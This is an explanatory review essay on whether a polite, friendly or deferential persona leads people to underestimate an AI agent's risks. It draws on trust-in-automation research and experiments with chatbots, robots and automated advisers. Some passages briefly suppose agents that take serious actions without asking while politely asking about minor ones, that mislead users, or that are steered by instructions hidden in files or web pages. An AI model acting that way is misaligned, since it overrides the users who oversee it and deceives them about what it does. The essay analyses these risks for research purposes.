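# Does a deferential, friendly persona lead people to underestimate an agent's risks?

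## The question and the concepts it needs

AI agents are AI systems that take actions, with tools or in the world, as well as producing answers. They edit files, run programs and send messages, and those that are robots move around among people. Developers usually give agents a polite and friendly persona, meaning a consistent manner and character in what they say and do. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied how people respond to machines with social manners since the 1990s, but they have not settled whether a polite, friendly manner leads people to think an agent is safer than it is.

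Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to get an old project running. After a few minutes the agent stops and says it would like to run `python3 setup.py` to install what the project needs. It asks whether that would be all right and adds that it can wait if the programmer wants to look first. The programmer has to allow or refuse the command.

The request is courteous but gives the programmer very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses this same command as an example of an opaque request, because it looks routine but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Some products display even less. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), certain agents ask only whether to allow "this action", others print the raw command, and a few add an explanation of the risk. *From Delegation to Action Approval*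 (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the finished code, so the programmer cannot count on catching a mistake by reading it later. Instructions hidden in a file or web page can also steer an agent that reads them, so an agent may make a dangerous request without any change in its manner.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that how closely people check such requests depends on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action, among other things. It is disputed whether a courteous tone increases that trust.

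Habit can also lead people to approve an agent's actions carelessly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in the session to about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was making the case for replacing manual approval with an automatic check, now the default on several of its plans, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. Still, the experiment did not vary the agent's tone, and habit alone seems enough to explain most of the result. Any effect of a friendly persona would add to inattention that is already high.

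### Warmth, competence and the judgement of intent

The main reason to expect an agent's manner to affect how people judge its risks comes from research on how people judge each other. In a 2007 review, *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, Fiske, Cuddy and Glick argue that people do this mostly along two dimensions: warmth, the impression that another party means well, and competence, the impression that it can do what it intends.

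People judge warmth before competence. Fiske and her co-authors give an evolutionary reason, which is that whether a stranger means harm matters more to survival than whether the stranger can carry it out. In laboratory studies, people recognise words about warmth faster than words about competence. Their snap judgements of a face seen for a tenth of a second also match their unhurried judgements more closely for trustworthiness than for competence. In a study of 200 trait words, warmth carried more weight than competence in overall evaluations (0.58 against 0.42).

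*A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, by Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, sets out the stereotype content model, which holds that many stereotypes of social groups are high on warmth and low on competence, or the reverse. Americans, for example, tend to see older people as warm but not very competent, and rich people as competent but cold. But individuals who seem warm also get a modest amount of extra credit for competence (the halo effect). The theory therefore doesn't settle whether a warm persona makes an agent seem more or less capable. A user who treats the agent as an individual may think it more capable because it is pleasant, while one who stereotypes it as "nice but dim" may check its work more.

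Fiske and colleagues report that people regard warm behaviour as weak evidence of good character, because anyone can put it on: "even evil people can be nice when it matters to them". They treat unfriendly behaviour as much stronger evidence. If users reasoned about agents in this way, they would correctly attribute a polite tone to the developer and discount it, so a friendly persona would be less likely to mislead them.

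Findings about people may not carry over to machines. In *The black sheep effect*, Steain, Stanton and Stevens (2019) had 72 people play a game of tracking an object hidden under a cup with two small humanoid robots. They varied the robots' warmth and competence, and measured trust by how often players dropped their own answer for a robot's. They found no effect of warmth. They also cite earlier research in which a robot's performance predicted trust better than its appearance or personality did. The game put little at risk, and a robot's advice about a cup differs from an agent's request for access to files, but the result is a reason not to assume that warmth always matters most.

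### Politeness and deference

Warmth is an impression an observer forms, and politeness is one of the things that can produce it. *Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987) gives the most influential account of politeness, built on the idea of "face", the public self-image that people want to keep. Positive face is the wish for others' approval, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. A request threatens the hearer's face because it presses the hearer to do something, and speakers use politeness to soften the threat.

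Dimitrova-Galaczi's *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness* illustrates the choices with a request to wash the dishes. "Wash the dishes" does nothing to protect the hearer's face. "How about washing the dishes for us?" appeals to solidarity, and so to positive face, while "Could you do the dishes?" respects the hearer's freedom, and so negative face. A speaker can also just hint, by wondering aloud whether any clean dishes are left. In the theory, how much politeness a request calls for depends on the sum of the social distance between the parties, the power of one over the other, and the size of the imposition. Among people, an elaborately polite request therefore often signals a large imposition. An agent's tone doesn't provide this signal if it asks to delete a folder as obligingly as it asks to list one.

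Lakoff (1973), in *The logic of politeness*, had earlier reduced politeness to three rules: do not impose, give options, and make the other person feel good by being friendly. She treated clarity as a separate demand and thought that politeness usually takes priority when the two conflict. She also noticed that a speaker can appear to offer a way out without really doing so. Someone who says "May I ask how much you paid for that vase?" has already asked. In the case of the programmer with the setup script, the agent does wait for an answer, but being able to allow or refuse a command is little help to someone who cannot tell what it will do.

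These rules help separate deference from friendliness. Deference means yielding to the user by asking first, offering options, not imposing, and accepting correction. It follows Lakoff's first two rules and attends to negative face, whereas friendliness follows the third and attends to positive face. An agent can have either without the other. "Great news, I've gone ahead and tidied up your database!" is friendly but not deferential, and "Awaiting confirmation" is deferential but rather cold. Where risk is concerned, friendliness suggests that the agent means well, and deference adds the suggestion that the user can stop it if it does not.

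That suggestion may be true. Asking before a destructive action is a safeguard if the agent does it every time, or if the software around the agent enforces it. But deferential wording is easy to produce, and an agent can use it while asking about minor actions and taking serious ones without asking.

Both theories of politeness are disputed. Dimitrova-Galaczi reviews objections from scholars of Japanese and Chinese, who argue that much politeness in those languages follows conventions for marking the parties' social positions rather than a strategy each speaker chooses. A tone that seems considerate in one country may seem merely correct in another, so the results of experiments on polite machines may not hold across countries.

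### Do people apply these rules to machines?

*Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviews a series of experiments and concludes that people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers". Researchers call this idea "computers are social actors". It differs from anthropomorphism, which means seeing human qualities in something that is not human, because a person can respond socially to a computer while sincerely denying that it has such qualities. In the best-known experiment, from 1994, a computer tutored students and praised its own teaching. The students then rated it, giving an average of 5.6 on that same computer and 4.5 on an identical one in another room, as if they were being polite to the first.

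The original study had about ten people in each group. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 people and found no difference, with a score of 5.7 on both machines. She suggests that the effect holds only while a technology is new. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, published in 2026, treats chatbots as still new enough and adds that they give richer social cues than a desktop computer could. That seems reasonable, given that the computer in Heyselaar's replication never called itself "I". However, *One size fits all?*, also from 2026, reports that in a standard test, people did not show robots the consideration they show other people. Even if the original finding holds, it concerns people's politeness towards a machine. Whether a machine's politeness makes people think it harmless needs separate evidence.

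### Trust, reliance and risk

Much confusion in this literature comes from using "trust" to mean several things. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude. It is a person's confidence that an agent will further their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or letting the system act. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as circumstances allow. A programmer may distrust an agent but approve its command because a deadline is an hour away, or trust it and still read the script out of professional habit. Asking people how much they trust an agent therefore doesn't measure what they would let it do.

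The basis for trust matters too. The most widely used definition of trust, according to Lee and See, is a willingness to be vulnerable, which Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed in 1995. The same three researchers traced trustworthiness to three qualities: ability (skill in the relevant domain), benevolence (goodwill towards the person who trusts) and integrity (adherence to principles which that person accepts). A warm manner most directly suggests benevolence. It offers hardly any evidence of ability and little of integrity, which for an agent would include reporting truthfully what it has done.

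Psychologists similarly distinguish cognitive trust, based on judged ability and reliability, from affective trust, based on felt care and goodwill. Cameron, de Saille and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of social-cognitive recovery strategies on likability, capability and trust*, observe that research on robots has mostly treated trust as a matter of capability. A questionnaire built on that view could miss any effect of friendliness on affective trust.

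Perceived risk is a person's own estimate of how likely and how bad the harm from a system would be. It depends on the setting as well as the agent. The programmer might think poorly of the agent but see little risk because the project is a disposable copy. They could also think highly of the agent but see a lot of risk because the same machine holds customer records.

Overreliance is accepting a system's output or action when it is wrong. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do. With agents that may mislead their users or act against their wishes, the term also covers an unfounded belief that the system will not deceive or cause harm. Both errors can occur without a persona. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to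 intervene. That system had not been given a friendly manner. Showing that a persona causes overreliance therefore requires a comparison with the same system without the persona.

We shouldn't expect every user to respond to deference in the same way. Lee and See cite research in which software that said "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant people, while software that said "Perhaps you should do this" appealed to submissive ones. A deferential agent may therefore reassure some users and irritate others.

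### The size of the error

Calibration is the match between perceived risk and actual risk. A simple way to express a failure of calibration is

gap = actual risk − perceived risk.

A positive gap means people underestimate the risk, and a negative gap means they overestimate it. Actual risk should mean the chance of harm if the user approves without checking, because otherwise a careful user would make the agent itself look safer. The measure doesn't include severity, so it suits cases where the possible harm is always the same.

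A persona can widen the gap by lowering perceived risk, raising actual risk, or both. The second effect is easy to overlook. Developers can give a model a warm tone by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on selected examples, and this may change more than the tone. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Invented case | Perceived risk | Actual risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
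| Plain agent | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Warm tone, same conduct | 7% | 10% | 3 points |
| Warmth training, same perception | 10% | 13% | 3 points |
| Warm tone and warmth training | 7% | 13% | 6 points |

In the last row, the user thinks the agent is safer than before, but it has become more dangerous. An experiment on users alone would measure only the fall in perceived risk, which is half of this gap, and a test of the model alone would measure only the rise in actual risk, which is the other half. If the user had first overestimated the plain agent's risk at 13%, a warm tone that lowered that estimate by three points would have corrected the error.

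The answer to the whole question is yes only if an agent's manner changes how risky people think it is, that perception changes how people behave, and the agent's manner is a poor guide to what it does. Each of these conditions needs separate evidence.

An agent's manner might not change how risky users think it is if they discount friendliness because it is easy to produce, or if they look only at performance. Even if it lowers perceived risk, people may behave as before. They would then be underestimating the agent's risks, but this would cause them no extra harm. Someone who already approves 97% of requests out of habit, for example, can hardly become more permissive. Stakes and setting may affect behavior, so researchers have also observed people in person, for instance when a robot asks to come through a locked dormitory door.

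The remaining condition concerns the agent, so studying users cannot settle it. If courteous agents do cause less harm than curt ones, a user who is less wary of them is judging them correctly, and the persona may even narrow the gap between perceived and actual risk.

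## How warmth changes the risk people perceive

Trust is the usual explanation for how a friendly persona could lower perceived risk. A name, a face or a chatty tone makes an agent seem more human, and people then assume it has ability and goodwill, as they might with a person. This raises cognitive and affective trust, and people who trust an adviser expect less harm from following its advice.

Some evidence links a model's warmth to people's trust in it. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, studied more than 2,000 interactions between people and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Warmth and competence both predicted how much people trusted the model, and warmth also predicted how human-like they found it. Separate evidence is needed to show that this trust changes how much risk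 people perceive.

### An adviser called David

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested how the human-like features of a simulated financial-advice chatbot affect the risk people perceive. They analysed the answers of 1,256 people, most of them American. The chatbot had either a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, and was named either "David" or "bot#156". Its writing style was either human-like, with a friendly tone and small talk, or machine-like, with an analytical and distant tone. Each participant was randomly assigned one of the eight resulting versions.

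Participants asked the adviser how to invest their savings and received a concrete recommendation. They then used seven-point scales to rate how human the adviser seemed, how much they trusted it in each of the two ways, and how risky it would be to follow the recommendation.

The adviser's writing style affected how human it seemed more than its photograph or name did. On average, people rated the friendly versions 4.00 for human-likeness and the machine-like versions 3.71. The photograph made a difference of 0.20 points, and the name made almost none. But none of the three features, alone or in combination, had a statistically significant effect on either kind of trust.

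This null result is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because the expected effect is small. Across participants, each extra point of perceived human-likeness was associated with about 0.22 points more cognitive trust. A style that adds 0.29 points of human-likeness should therefore add only about 0.06 points of cognitive trust, which even a study of this size would probably not detect. This estimate also suggests that a friendly style alone can't increase cognitive trust much by making an agent seem more human.

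To follow the route as far as perceived risk, Reani and colleagues used regression, which estimates how one rating changes with another while the rest stay fixed. Across the whole sample, people who found the adviser more human thought its recommendation slightly *riskier*, by 0.084 points for each point of human-likeness. Two opposing effects make up that figure. One point more human-likeness went with 0.218 points more cognitive trust, and one point more cognitive trust went with 0.320 points less perceived risk. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, the part that runs through cognitive trust:

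0.218 × (−0.320) ≈ −0.070.

The direct effect, which is the association between human-likeness and perceived risk with cognitive trust held constant, was +0.154. Adding the indirect effect through trust gives the total effect of +0.084. So trust lowered perceived risk, as the theory predicts, but something else about human-likeness raised it by more.

The balance depended on how much people thought they knew about finance. The next table gives estimates for people one standard deviation below and above the average in self-rated knowledge. Each number is the change in perceived risk for one extra point of human-likeness.

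| Financial knowledge | Through cognitive trust | Direct effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.093 | +0.042 | −0.051 |
| High | −0.060 | +0.161 | +0.101 |

People who know little about finance perceive slightly less risk with a more human adviser, while people who know a lot perceive slightly more. Reani and colleagues suggest that experts respond badly to warmth, perhaps because an emotional tone reminds them of selling. If this held for coding agents, a friendly manner would reassure the users least able to check a command for themselves.

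But these sums are weak evidence. The direct effect at low knowledge was not distinguishable from zero, so the first sum might be zero too. The sums also leave out affective trust. Reani and colleagues write in their abstract that both kinds of trust reduce perceived risk, but in their regressions people with more affective trust saw slightly more risk, and in some versions of the analysis the link disappeared. Based on a rough calculation from their coefficients, including affective trust would add about 0.03 to each sum, bringing them to about −0.02 and +0.13.

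These effects are also very small on a seven-point scale. The friendly style raised human-likeness by 0.29 points, so the sums in the table imply that it would lower perceived risk by about 0.015 points among less knowledgeable people and raise it by about 0.03 points among more knowledgeable people.

Finally, the experiment controlled which version of the chatbot people used, but not how much they trusted it. Someone who already likes AI may see the chatbot as humanlike, trust it and think its advice is safe, without any one of these opinions causing another. A regression cannot fully rule this out.

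### Voices, pronouns and shopping

A larger study, *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), separated single cues more cleanly. In it, 2,165 American adults asked a simulated language model twenty set questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone got the same answers, except that the opening words were either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard a computer-generated voice speak them.

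The voice made the system seem more human and its answers more accurate. Neither the voice nor the word "I" had an overall effect on perceived risk, on whether people said they would check the answer elsewhere, or on how trustworthy they found the system. The word "I" did make answers about medications seem less risky and answers about careers seem riskier. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, reported a similar pattern among 1,530 adults. The voice raised perceived accuracy in every generation from Gen Z to the Baby Boomers, and "I" had no overall effect.

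Reani and colleagues overstate the 2024 experiment when they cite it as showing a clear effect of human-likeness on perceived risk. However, the experiment may also have missed part of any effect. Participants rated how risky it would be "if the system got this information wrong", so their ratings measured how bad an error would be rather than how likely it was. If the voice persuaded listeners that errors were rare, they could still give the same risk rating. The higher accuracy ratings may therefore be better evidence that the voice lowered people's estimate of how likely the system was to be wrong.

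The most direct test of warmth itself, rather than of a voice or a pronoun, comes from online shopping. In *Rethinking conversation styles of chatbots from the customer perspective*, Xiao, Yazan and Situmeang (2024) assigned 320 people to a chatbot that was either warm or cold and either competent or incompetent in conversation. Customers perceived less risk with the warm chatbot, but competence had no significant effect on perceived risk. Competence, unlike warmth, made them more willing to accept the chatbot.

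This result is nearly the opposite of the financial study's, where cognitive trust was associated with lower perceived risk and affective trust was not. The kind of risk may explain some of the difference. A shopper may worry mainly about whether the seller means to treat them fairly, while an investor also has to worry about whether the adviser is good at picking investments. An agent with access to someone's files raises both worries, so neither experiment settles how risky its users would think it is. Still, Xiao and colleagues varied warmth directly and found that it lowered perceived risk, which is the clearest positive result for chatbots.

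As in other studies that varied human-likeness, people in the 2024 experiment by Cohn and colleagues who rated the system as more human also rated it as more trustworthy, even though neither the voice nor the pronoun changed the trust ratings. Part of that correlation comes from the questionnaire, because one of the five ratings in the human-likeness score was competence. Anyone who thought the system competent would tend to score it higher on both. Findings about how human an agent seems are therefore weaker evidence about the effects of design than findings from changing the design itself.

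### A car called Iris and a robot that gloats

Experiments with moving machines are closer to handing a task to an agent. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, a second had a car that could steer and control its own speed, and a third had the same self-driving car with the name Iris and a recorded female voice. The experimenter read the second group much the same script that Iris's voice used with the third, so these two groups received similar information.

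People trusted Iris more than the nameless self-driving car on a measure that combined answers to eight questions with reactions to a crash. The questions covered, among other things, how safe people would feel if they owned the car and how willing they were to give up control to it. The answers did not differ significantly between the two self-driving cars. The difference in trust came mainly from how people reacted when another vehicle pulled out and hit them. Researchers recorded the change in each driver's heart rate, and students who watched the videos judged how startled the driver looked. On these two measures combined, people with Iris stayed calmer. They also blamed their car less for the crash, which was the other driver's fault.

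Calm during a crash may not be a sign of trust. People in the nameless self-driving car reported trusting their car far more than people in the ordinary car did, but by the same bodily measures they were no calmer. A familiar voice might soothe someone without changing how often they expect the car to crash.

Waytz and colleagues also found that the car's apparent mind statistically accounted for the extra trust. They measured mind by asking how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. A good driver needs all these abilities, so the result may mean only that people trusted the car they thought drove better. Epley says in Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2* that General Motors supported the research with a grant and wanted to know whether people would trust such cars. Greater trust is a success for a manufacturer.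 It is an error only if the car doesn't deserve it, and the experiment did not vary how well the car drove.

Robot studies can also vary the machine's apparent intentions. In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* (2021), Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues showed people videos of Pepper, a humanoid service robot, during a shell game, in which a player guesses which of three shells hides an object. In the first study, 155 viewers saw the robot guess correctly either three times out of four or only once. Viewers trusted the more competent robot more.

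In the second study, with 157 viewers, the robot advised a human player. The warm robot commiserated when the player lost, gave correct advice and cheered the player's wins. The cold one belittled the player, gave misleading advice and cheered when it worked. On a five-point scale, viewers rated the warm robot's trustworthiness at 3.37 and the cold one's at 2.22. The gap was much smaller when they rated whether they would rely on the robot's judgement themselves, at 3.40 for the warm robot and 2.90 for the cold one on a seven-point scale.

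The cold robot deceived the person it was supposed to help, so viewers were right to trust it less, and their reaction isn't evidence about friendly manners. In a separate comparison of manner, some viewers saw a robot with a name, a voice and gestures, while others saw a nameless robot that displayed its answers on a screen. This difference had no significant effect on trust in either study. In the similar game that Steain and colleagues ran with real robots, warmth did not change how often players took a robot's answer. People seem to care about a robot's intentions when its conduct reveals them, but these experiments give little sign that they infer good intentions from presentation alone.

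### Feeling comfortable and judging harm unlikely

The calm drivers in the simulator raise a wider problem about measurement. Researchers who work with robots often ask about "perceived safety", which sounds like the reverse of perceived risk. Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi (2021) review ways of measuring it in *Do you feel safe with your robot?*. One common instrument is the Godspeed questionnaire, a set of rating scales for robots that Reani and colleagues used to measure human-likeness. Its developers define perceived safety as a person's perception of danger together with their level of comfort during the interaction. Other questionnaires ask about fear, surprise or disgust. Some researchers record heart rate and other bodily signals, or analyse people's faces on video.

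Akalin and colleagues used all three kinds of measure while 27 young adults played a quiz game with a robot. In some rounds the researchers changed the robot's behaviour to cause discomfort, reduce the players' sense of control or make them distrust it. Players who felt comfortable, in control and trusting also tended to feel safe. Bodily signals predicted players' safety ratings better than facial expressions did. But an earlier study that the researchers cite found no relationship between heart rate and people's sense of security, so a steady pulse may not even show that someone feels safe.

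Measuring comfort makes sense for a robot that shares a room with people. A robot arm that always stops just short of someone's hand may never injure anyone but still be frightening to work beside, and its designers need to know that. Comfort can be misleading, though, when it is used as an estimate of harm, because a programmer may feel completely at ease with a cheerful coding agent and still think there's a fair chance it will break something.

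A friendly persona could easily make users more comfortable with an agent without changing how much harm they expect from it. Ratings of perceived safety would then rise even though the gap between perceived and actual risk had not changed. To measure that gap, researchers would have to ask users about the harm itself, such as how many of a hundred of the agent's commands would cause damage if the user approved them all without reading them. Researchers could compare that estimate with the actual number, which they can't do with a comfort rating.

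### Power, control and deference

Human-likeness can also make things seem more dangerous. Kim and McGill (2011), in *Gaming with Mr. Slot or Gaming the Slot Machine?*, argue that people who see an object as human expect of it what they expect of other people. They expect to get their way with it if they feel powerful and to be at its mercy if they feel powerless.

In their first experiment, 61 students wrote about a time when they had power over others or a time when others had power over them. They then looked at a picture of a slot machine on which three small red bars either formed two eyes and a mouth or joined into a strip. Among students who had recalled being powerless, the face raised perceived risk from 4.81 to 5.41 on a seven-point scale. Among those who had recalled being powerful, it lowered perceived risk from 5.02 to 4.53, though this second difference was not significant by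 the usual standard. The powerful students were also much keener to play the machine with a face.

A second experiment, with 84 students, replaced the slot machine with a leaflet about skin cancer. One version described cancers as members of a crime family who attack people. As in the first experiment, this version made the disease seem more serious to students who felt powerless and less serious to those who felt powerful. The students' sense of control over the disease partly explained the difference. The samples were small and several of the comparisons were borderline, but the reversal appeared in both experiments.

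A deferential agent treats its user as the one in charge, which may make the user feel powerful. If Kim and McGill are right, a human-like manner should then lower perceived risk, but the same manner should raise it in an agent that overrides its user. On this view, friendliness combined with deference would lower perceived risk, while friendliness without deference might raise it.

That is an extrapolation, since slot machines and tumours don't defer to people. It also fits poorly with the financial study, in which people who knew a lot about investing saw more risk the more human the adviser seemed. The theory suggests that a human-like adviser should reassure them, since they presumably feel more in control of an investment decision. Knowing a subject is different from having power over others, but one would have to matter more in practice, and nobody has shown which.

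Other evidence on control points in the expected direction but is inconclusive. In the quiz game, the robot's attempts to reduce players' sense of control also affected how safe they felt. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people could adjust a chatbot's personality with sliders, including one for subservience. Participants valued the control, saw the chatbot as more human and reported greater trust. But everyone had the sliders, so the study can't separate the effect of control from the effect of getting a personality they liked.

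Robots may not need polite wording to get people to cooperate, either. In *Contextualized Affective Interactions With Robots*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2021) summarise an experiment on conflicts between people and robots. Polite and assertive strategies both gained compliance, but people were less accepting of threats and commands. People may comply with a robot for many reasons besides thinking it is safe.

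There is little evidence on deference. A direct test would keep the agent's actions and permissions the same and change only whether it words its requests deferentially. Comparing obedient robots with disobedient ones would not isolate the effect of wording, because a robot that can ignore commands is harder to stop, and people may be right to find it more threatening.

### Does friendliness look incompetent?

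A friendly persona could plausibly make people more careful. Informal language can make an adviser look unprofessional, especially in fields such as finance where people expect detachment. If users think a chatty agent is less capable, they will expect more mistakes and check its work more closely. Reani and colleagues raised this possibility before they ran their experiment.

Their results give the argument little support as a general rule. The friendly style did not significantly lower cognitive trust, and people who found the adviser more human tended to think it more capable. In the first of the shell-game studies by Christoforakos and colleagues, giving the robot a name, voice and gestures raised its perceived competence from 3.35 to 3.79 on a seven-point scale, although its guesses were no better. The shopping experiment is the hardest to reconcile with the argument, because the researchers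 varied competence separately and warmth still lowered perceived risk.

Style may also matter less than either side assumes. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot and then read its answer to a moral dilemma. One version was formal and task-focused, to convey competence. The chatbot's conversational style alone did not guarantee that people would trust it.

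The argument is more plausible for experts. Knowledgeable investors were the group in which human-likeness was associated with higher perceived risk, and experienced programmers might likewise be wary of a chatty agent. But even among those investors, cognitive trust did not account for the direct effect, so a loss of apparent competence can't be the whole explanation.

Looking incompetent would make an agent seem riskier in some respects but less risky in others. Waytz and colleagues observe that a robot built to kill should seem more lethal and more sinister if it appears able to think and plan. By the same reasoning, an agent that appears less able to think and plan should seem less dangerous. A user who finds a coding agent sweet but a little dim may check its code for bugs and never consider that it could find the password file.

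## Whether politeness makes up for unreliable work

People who have used a system for a while can judge it by its record as well as its manner. If mistakes lower their trust in a polite system as much as in a curt one, experience should correct a false first impression. But if politeness leads them to overlook or excuse mistakes, they could keep underestimating the risk for as long as they use the system.

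### The engine-fault adviser

*Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* (Parasuraman and Miller, 2004) provides the best-known evidence that good manners can offset poor reliability. It studied machines that make no attempt to seem like people. Participants flew a simulated aircraft while an automated adviser helped them diagnose engine faults. The adviser was correct either 80% or 60% of the time, and it either waited for the operator (good "etiquette") or kept interrupting and hurrying the operator (bad etiquette).

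Guyton (2021) summarises the results in *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, a Clemson University master's thesis meant to extend this experiment. Participants trusted the considerate adviser more and performed better with it. Their performance with the considerate adviser at 60% reliability nearly matched their performance with the inconsiderate one at 80%. That is a large effect, because an adviser at 60% reliability makes twice as many mistakes as one at 80%. However, there were only sixteen participants, some of them pilots, so the true size of the effect is uncertain.

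The extra trust would be a mistake if operators overestimated how often the considerate adviser was right. Suppose the less reliable adviser is right six times in ten, but its good manners raise an operator's estimate from six to eight. The operator will then accept diagnoses that need checking. A general rating of trust can't show whether operators made this error.

Misplaced trust is a less plausible explanation for the better performance, since accepting bad advice more readily should make diagnoses worse. Part of the gain was probably real. An operator who isn't dealing with interruptions has more attention for the instruments and a better chance of noticing that the advice is wrong.

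A later experiment on interruptions supports this explanation. *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2012) tested a wearable assistant for soldiers that used brain and heart sensors to estimate how busy the wearer was. When the wearer was overloaded, it diverted unimportant radio messages to a handheld computer as text. Timing interruptions this way improved people's performance on their main task without any need for a pleasant tone, but it made them less aware of what was happening in their other tasks.

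Interrupting less is not always safer. Dorneich and colleagues define etiquette as doing what suits the situation. They point out that it would be wrong to interrupt a pilot during landing with a baseball score but right to do so because the landing gear has failed. An agent that avoids bothering its user could hold back a warning the user needs.

### Rude messages and better scores

If timing explains much of the flight result, changing the tone alone should improve performance less. In two experiments, performance was better with the ruder tone.

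In the first, *Could you be a little nicer?* (2009), de Visser, Shaw and colleagues asked 14 people to monitor unmanned vehicles in a firefighting simulation and send them where they were needed. An automated assistant recommended vehicles in a friendly or rude voice, and was 80% or 60% reliable. In preliminary results, people made more accurate decisions with the rude voice. The researchers also asked questions during the task to test how well people were following events. People scored lowest on these with the friendly, 60% reliable assistant, although an unreliable assistant needs the closest watching. The sample is too small to establish this pattern, but we would expect it if a friendly voice makes people relax.

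In the larger Clemson experiment, Guyton analysed data from 204 students who did the task online at home. In one version they played taxi dispatchers who had ten seconds to find the closest pair of taxi and customer on a map. In the other they played military commanders who had to pair friendly and enemy units in the same way. An automated aid either listed the possible pairs and their distances in random order or sorted them from best to worst. It was 80% reliable in some blocks of trials and 60% in others.

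The system had no name, face or voice. It was polite or rude only in the message it displayed after each decision. After a correct answer, the polite system praised and encouraged the student, while the rude one displayed only "correct answer". After a mistake, the polite system apologised and told the student they would get the next one, while the rude one displayed messages in red such as "you are wrong, you cost the company the fare".

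In the taxi task, students chose correctly 68.9% of the time with the rude system and 64.3% with the polite one. In the military task, politeness made no difference to accuracy. Across both tasks, accuracy was slightly higher with the rude system when it sorted its suggestions (about 74% against 71%), but not when it listed them in random order. These differences are less certain than they look, because the statistical tests treat more than 800 blocks of trials as separate observations when they came from only 204 people.

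Students with the rude system also said they relied more on the sorted suggestions, rating their reliance at 59.8 on average on a scale from 10 to 100, against 53 with the polite system. *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance*, a summary by Clemson's catlab of a 2024 paper on what appears to be the same experiment, describes this as an increase in automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid even when it is wrong. The extra reliance improved performance when the aid was most capable, with sorted suggestions and 80% reliability. This is plausible because a student who always took the top suggestion would be right about 80% of the time with the better aid but only about 60% with the worse one.

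In this experiment, students relied more on the aid when it was rude than when it was polite. One explanation is that the messages were about the students' work, not the aid's. Students with the polite system were more confident that they could manage without the aid (66.7 against 62.8). Guyton interprets this as greater trust in the polite automation, but the question measured the students' trust in themselves. Praising users may reduce their reliance on a system, while describing the system's abilities warmly might increase it.

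Trust did not differ overall between the polite and rude systems, but students rated their workload higher with the rude one, mainly in the military task. Guyton suggests several reasons why they may still have done better with it, including that the blunt messages were quicker to read, kept them alert or made the task seem more important. None of these reasons involves students judging how often the aid was wrong.

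### A robot that brings the wrong cube

*Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* (Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent challenge to the idea that politeness can compensate for errors. It reports two experiments with a total of 59 engineering students in Israel. Each student worked with a robot that was polite or strict, and that performed correctly or made deliberate errors, in all four combinations.

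In the first experiment, 30 students stacked coloured cubes that a small robot arm brought to them. The polite version followed all three of Lakoff's rules. It greeted the student on a screen, let them choose which cube to fetch next, and thanked them at the end. The strict version displayed an instruction and brought the cubes in its own order. In the second experiment, 29 students used a wheeled robot to collect the letters of a three-letter word from three rooms. They could see only the video from its camera, not the robot. The polite version let them choose the next room, while the strict version chose for them.

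After each round, students rated their enjoyment, satisfaction and trust on five-point scales, with two questions for each. The next table gives the median trust ratings.

| Robot's behaviour | Robot arm | Wheeled robot |
|---|---|---|
| Polite and correct | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Strict and correct | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Strict with errors | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| Polite with errors | 1.25 | 4.00 |

A Friedman test, which checks whether the same people rate several conditions differently, found clear differences in enjoyment (χ²(3) = 59.21), satisfaction (χ²(3) = 72.51) and trust (χ²(3) = 70.72), all with p < 0.001. Kumar and colleagues then compared the conditions in pairs. With the arm, students rated the strict but correct robot far above the polite but error-prone one for enjoyment (z = 4.98), satisfaction (z = 5.81) and trust (z = 6.57), all with p < 0.0001.

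The paper's abstract reports the same result for both robots, but the tests support it only for the arm. For the wheeled robot, z was 0.26, 0.26 and 1.42 on the same three measures, with p-values from 0.92 to 1.00. This comparison also changes two things at once, since one robot was strict and correct while the other was polite and wrong. It shows that correct work mattered more to these students than courtesy did. Testing whether courtesy softens the effect of an error requires comparing the two robots that made errors.

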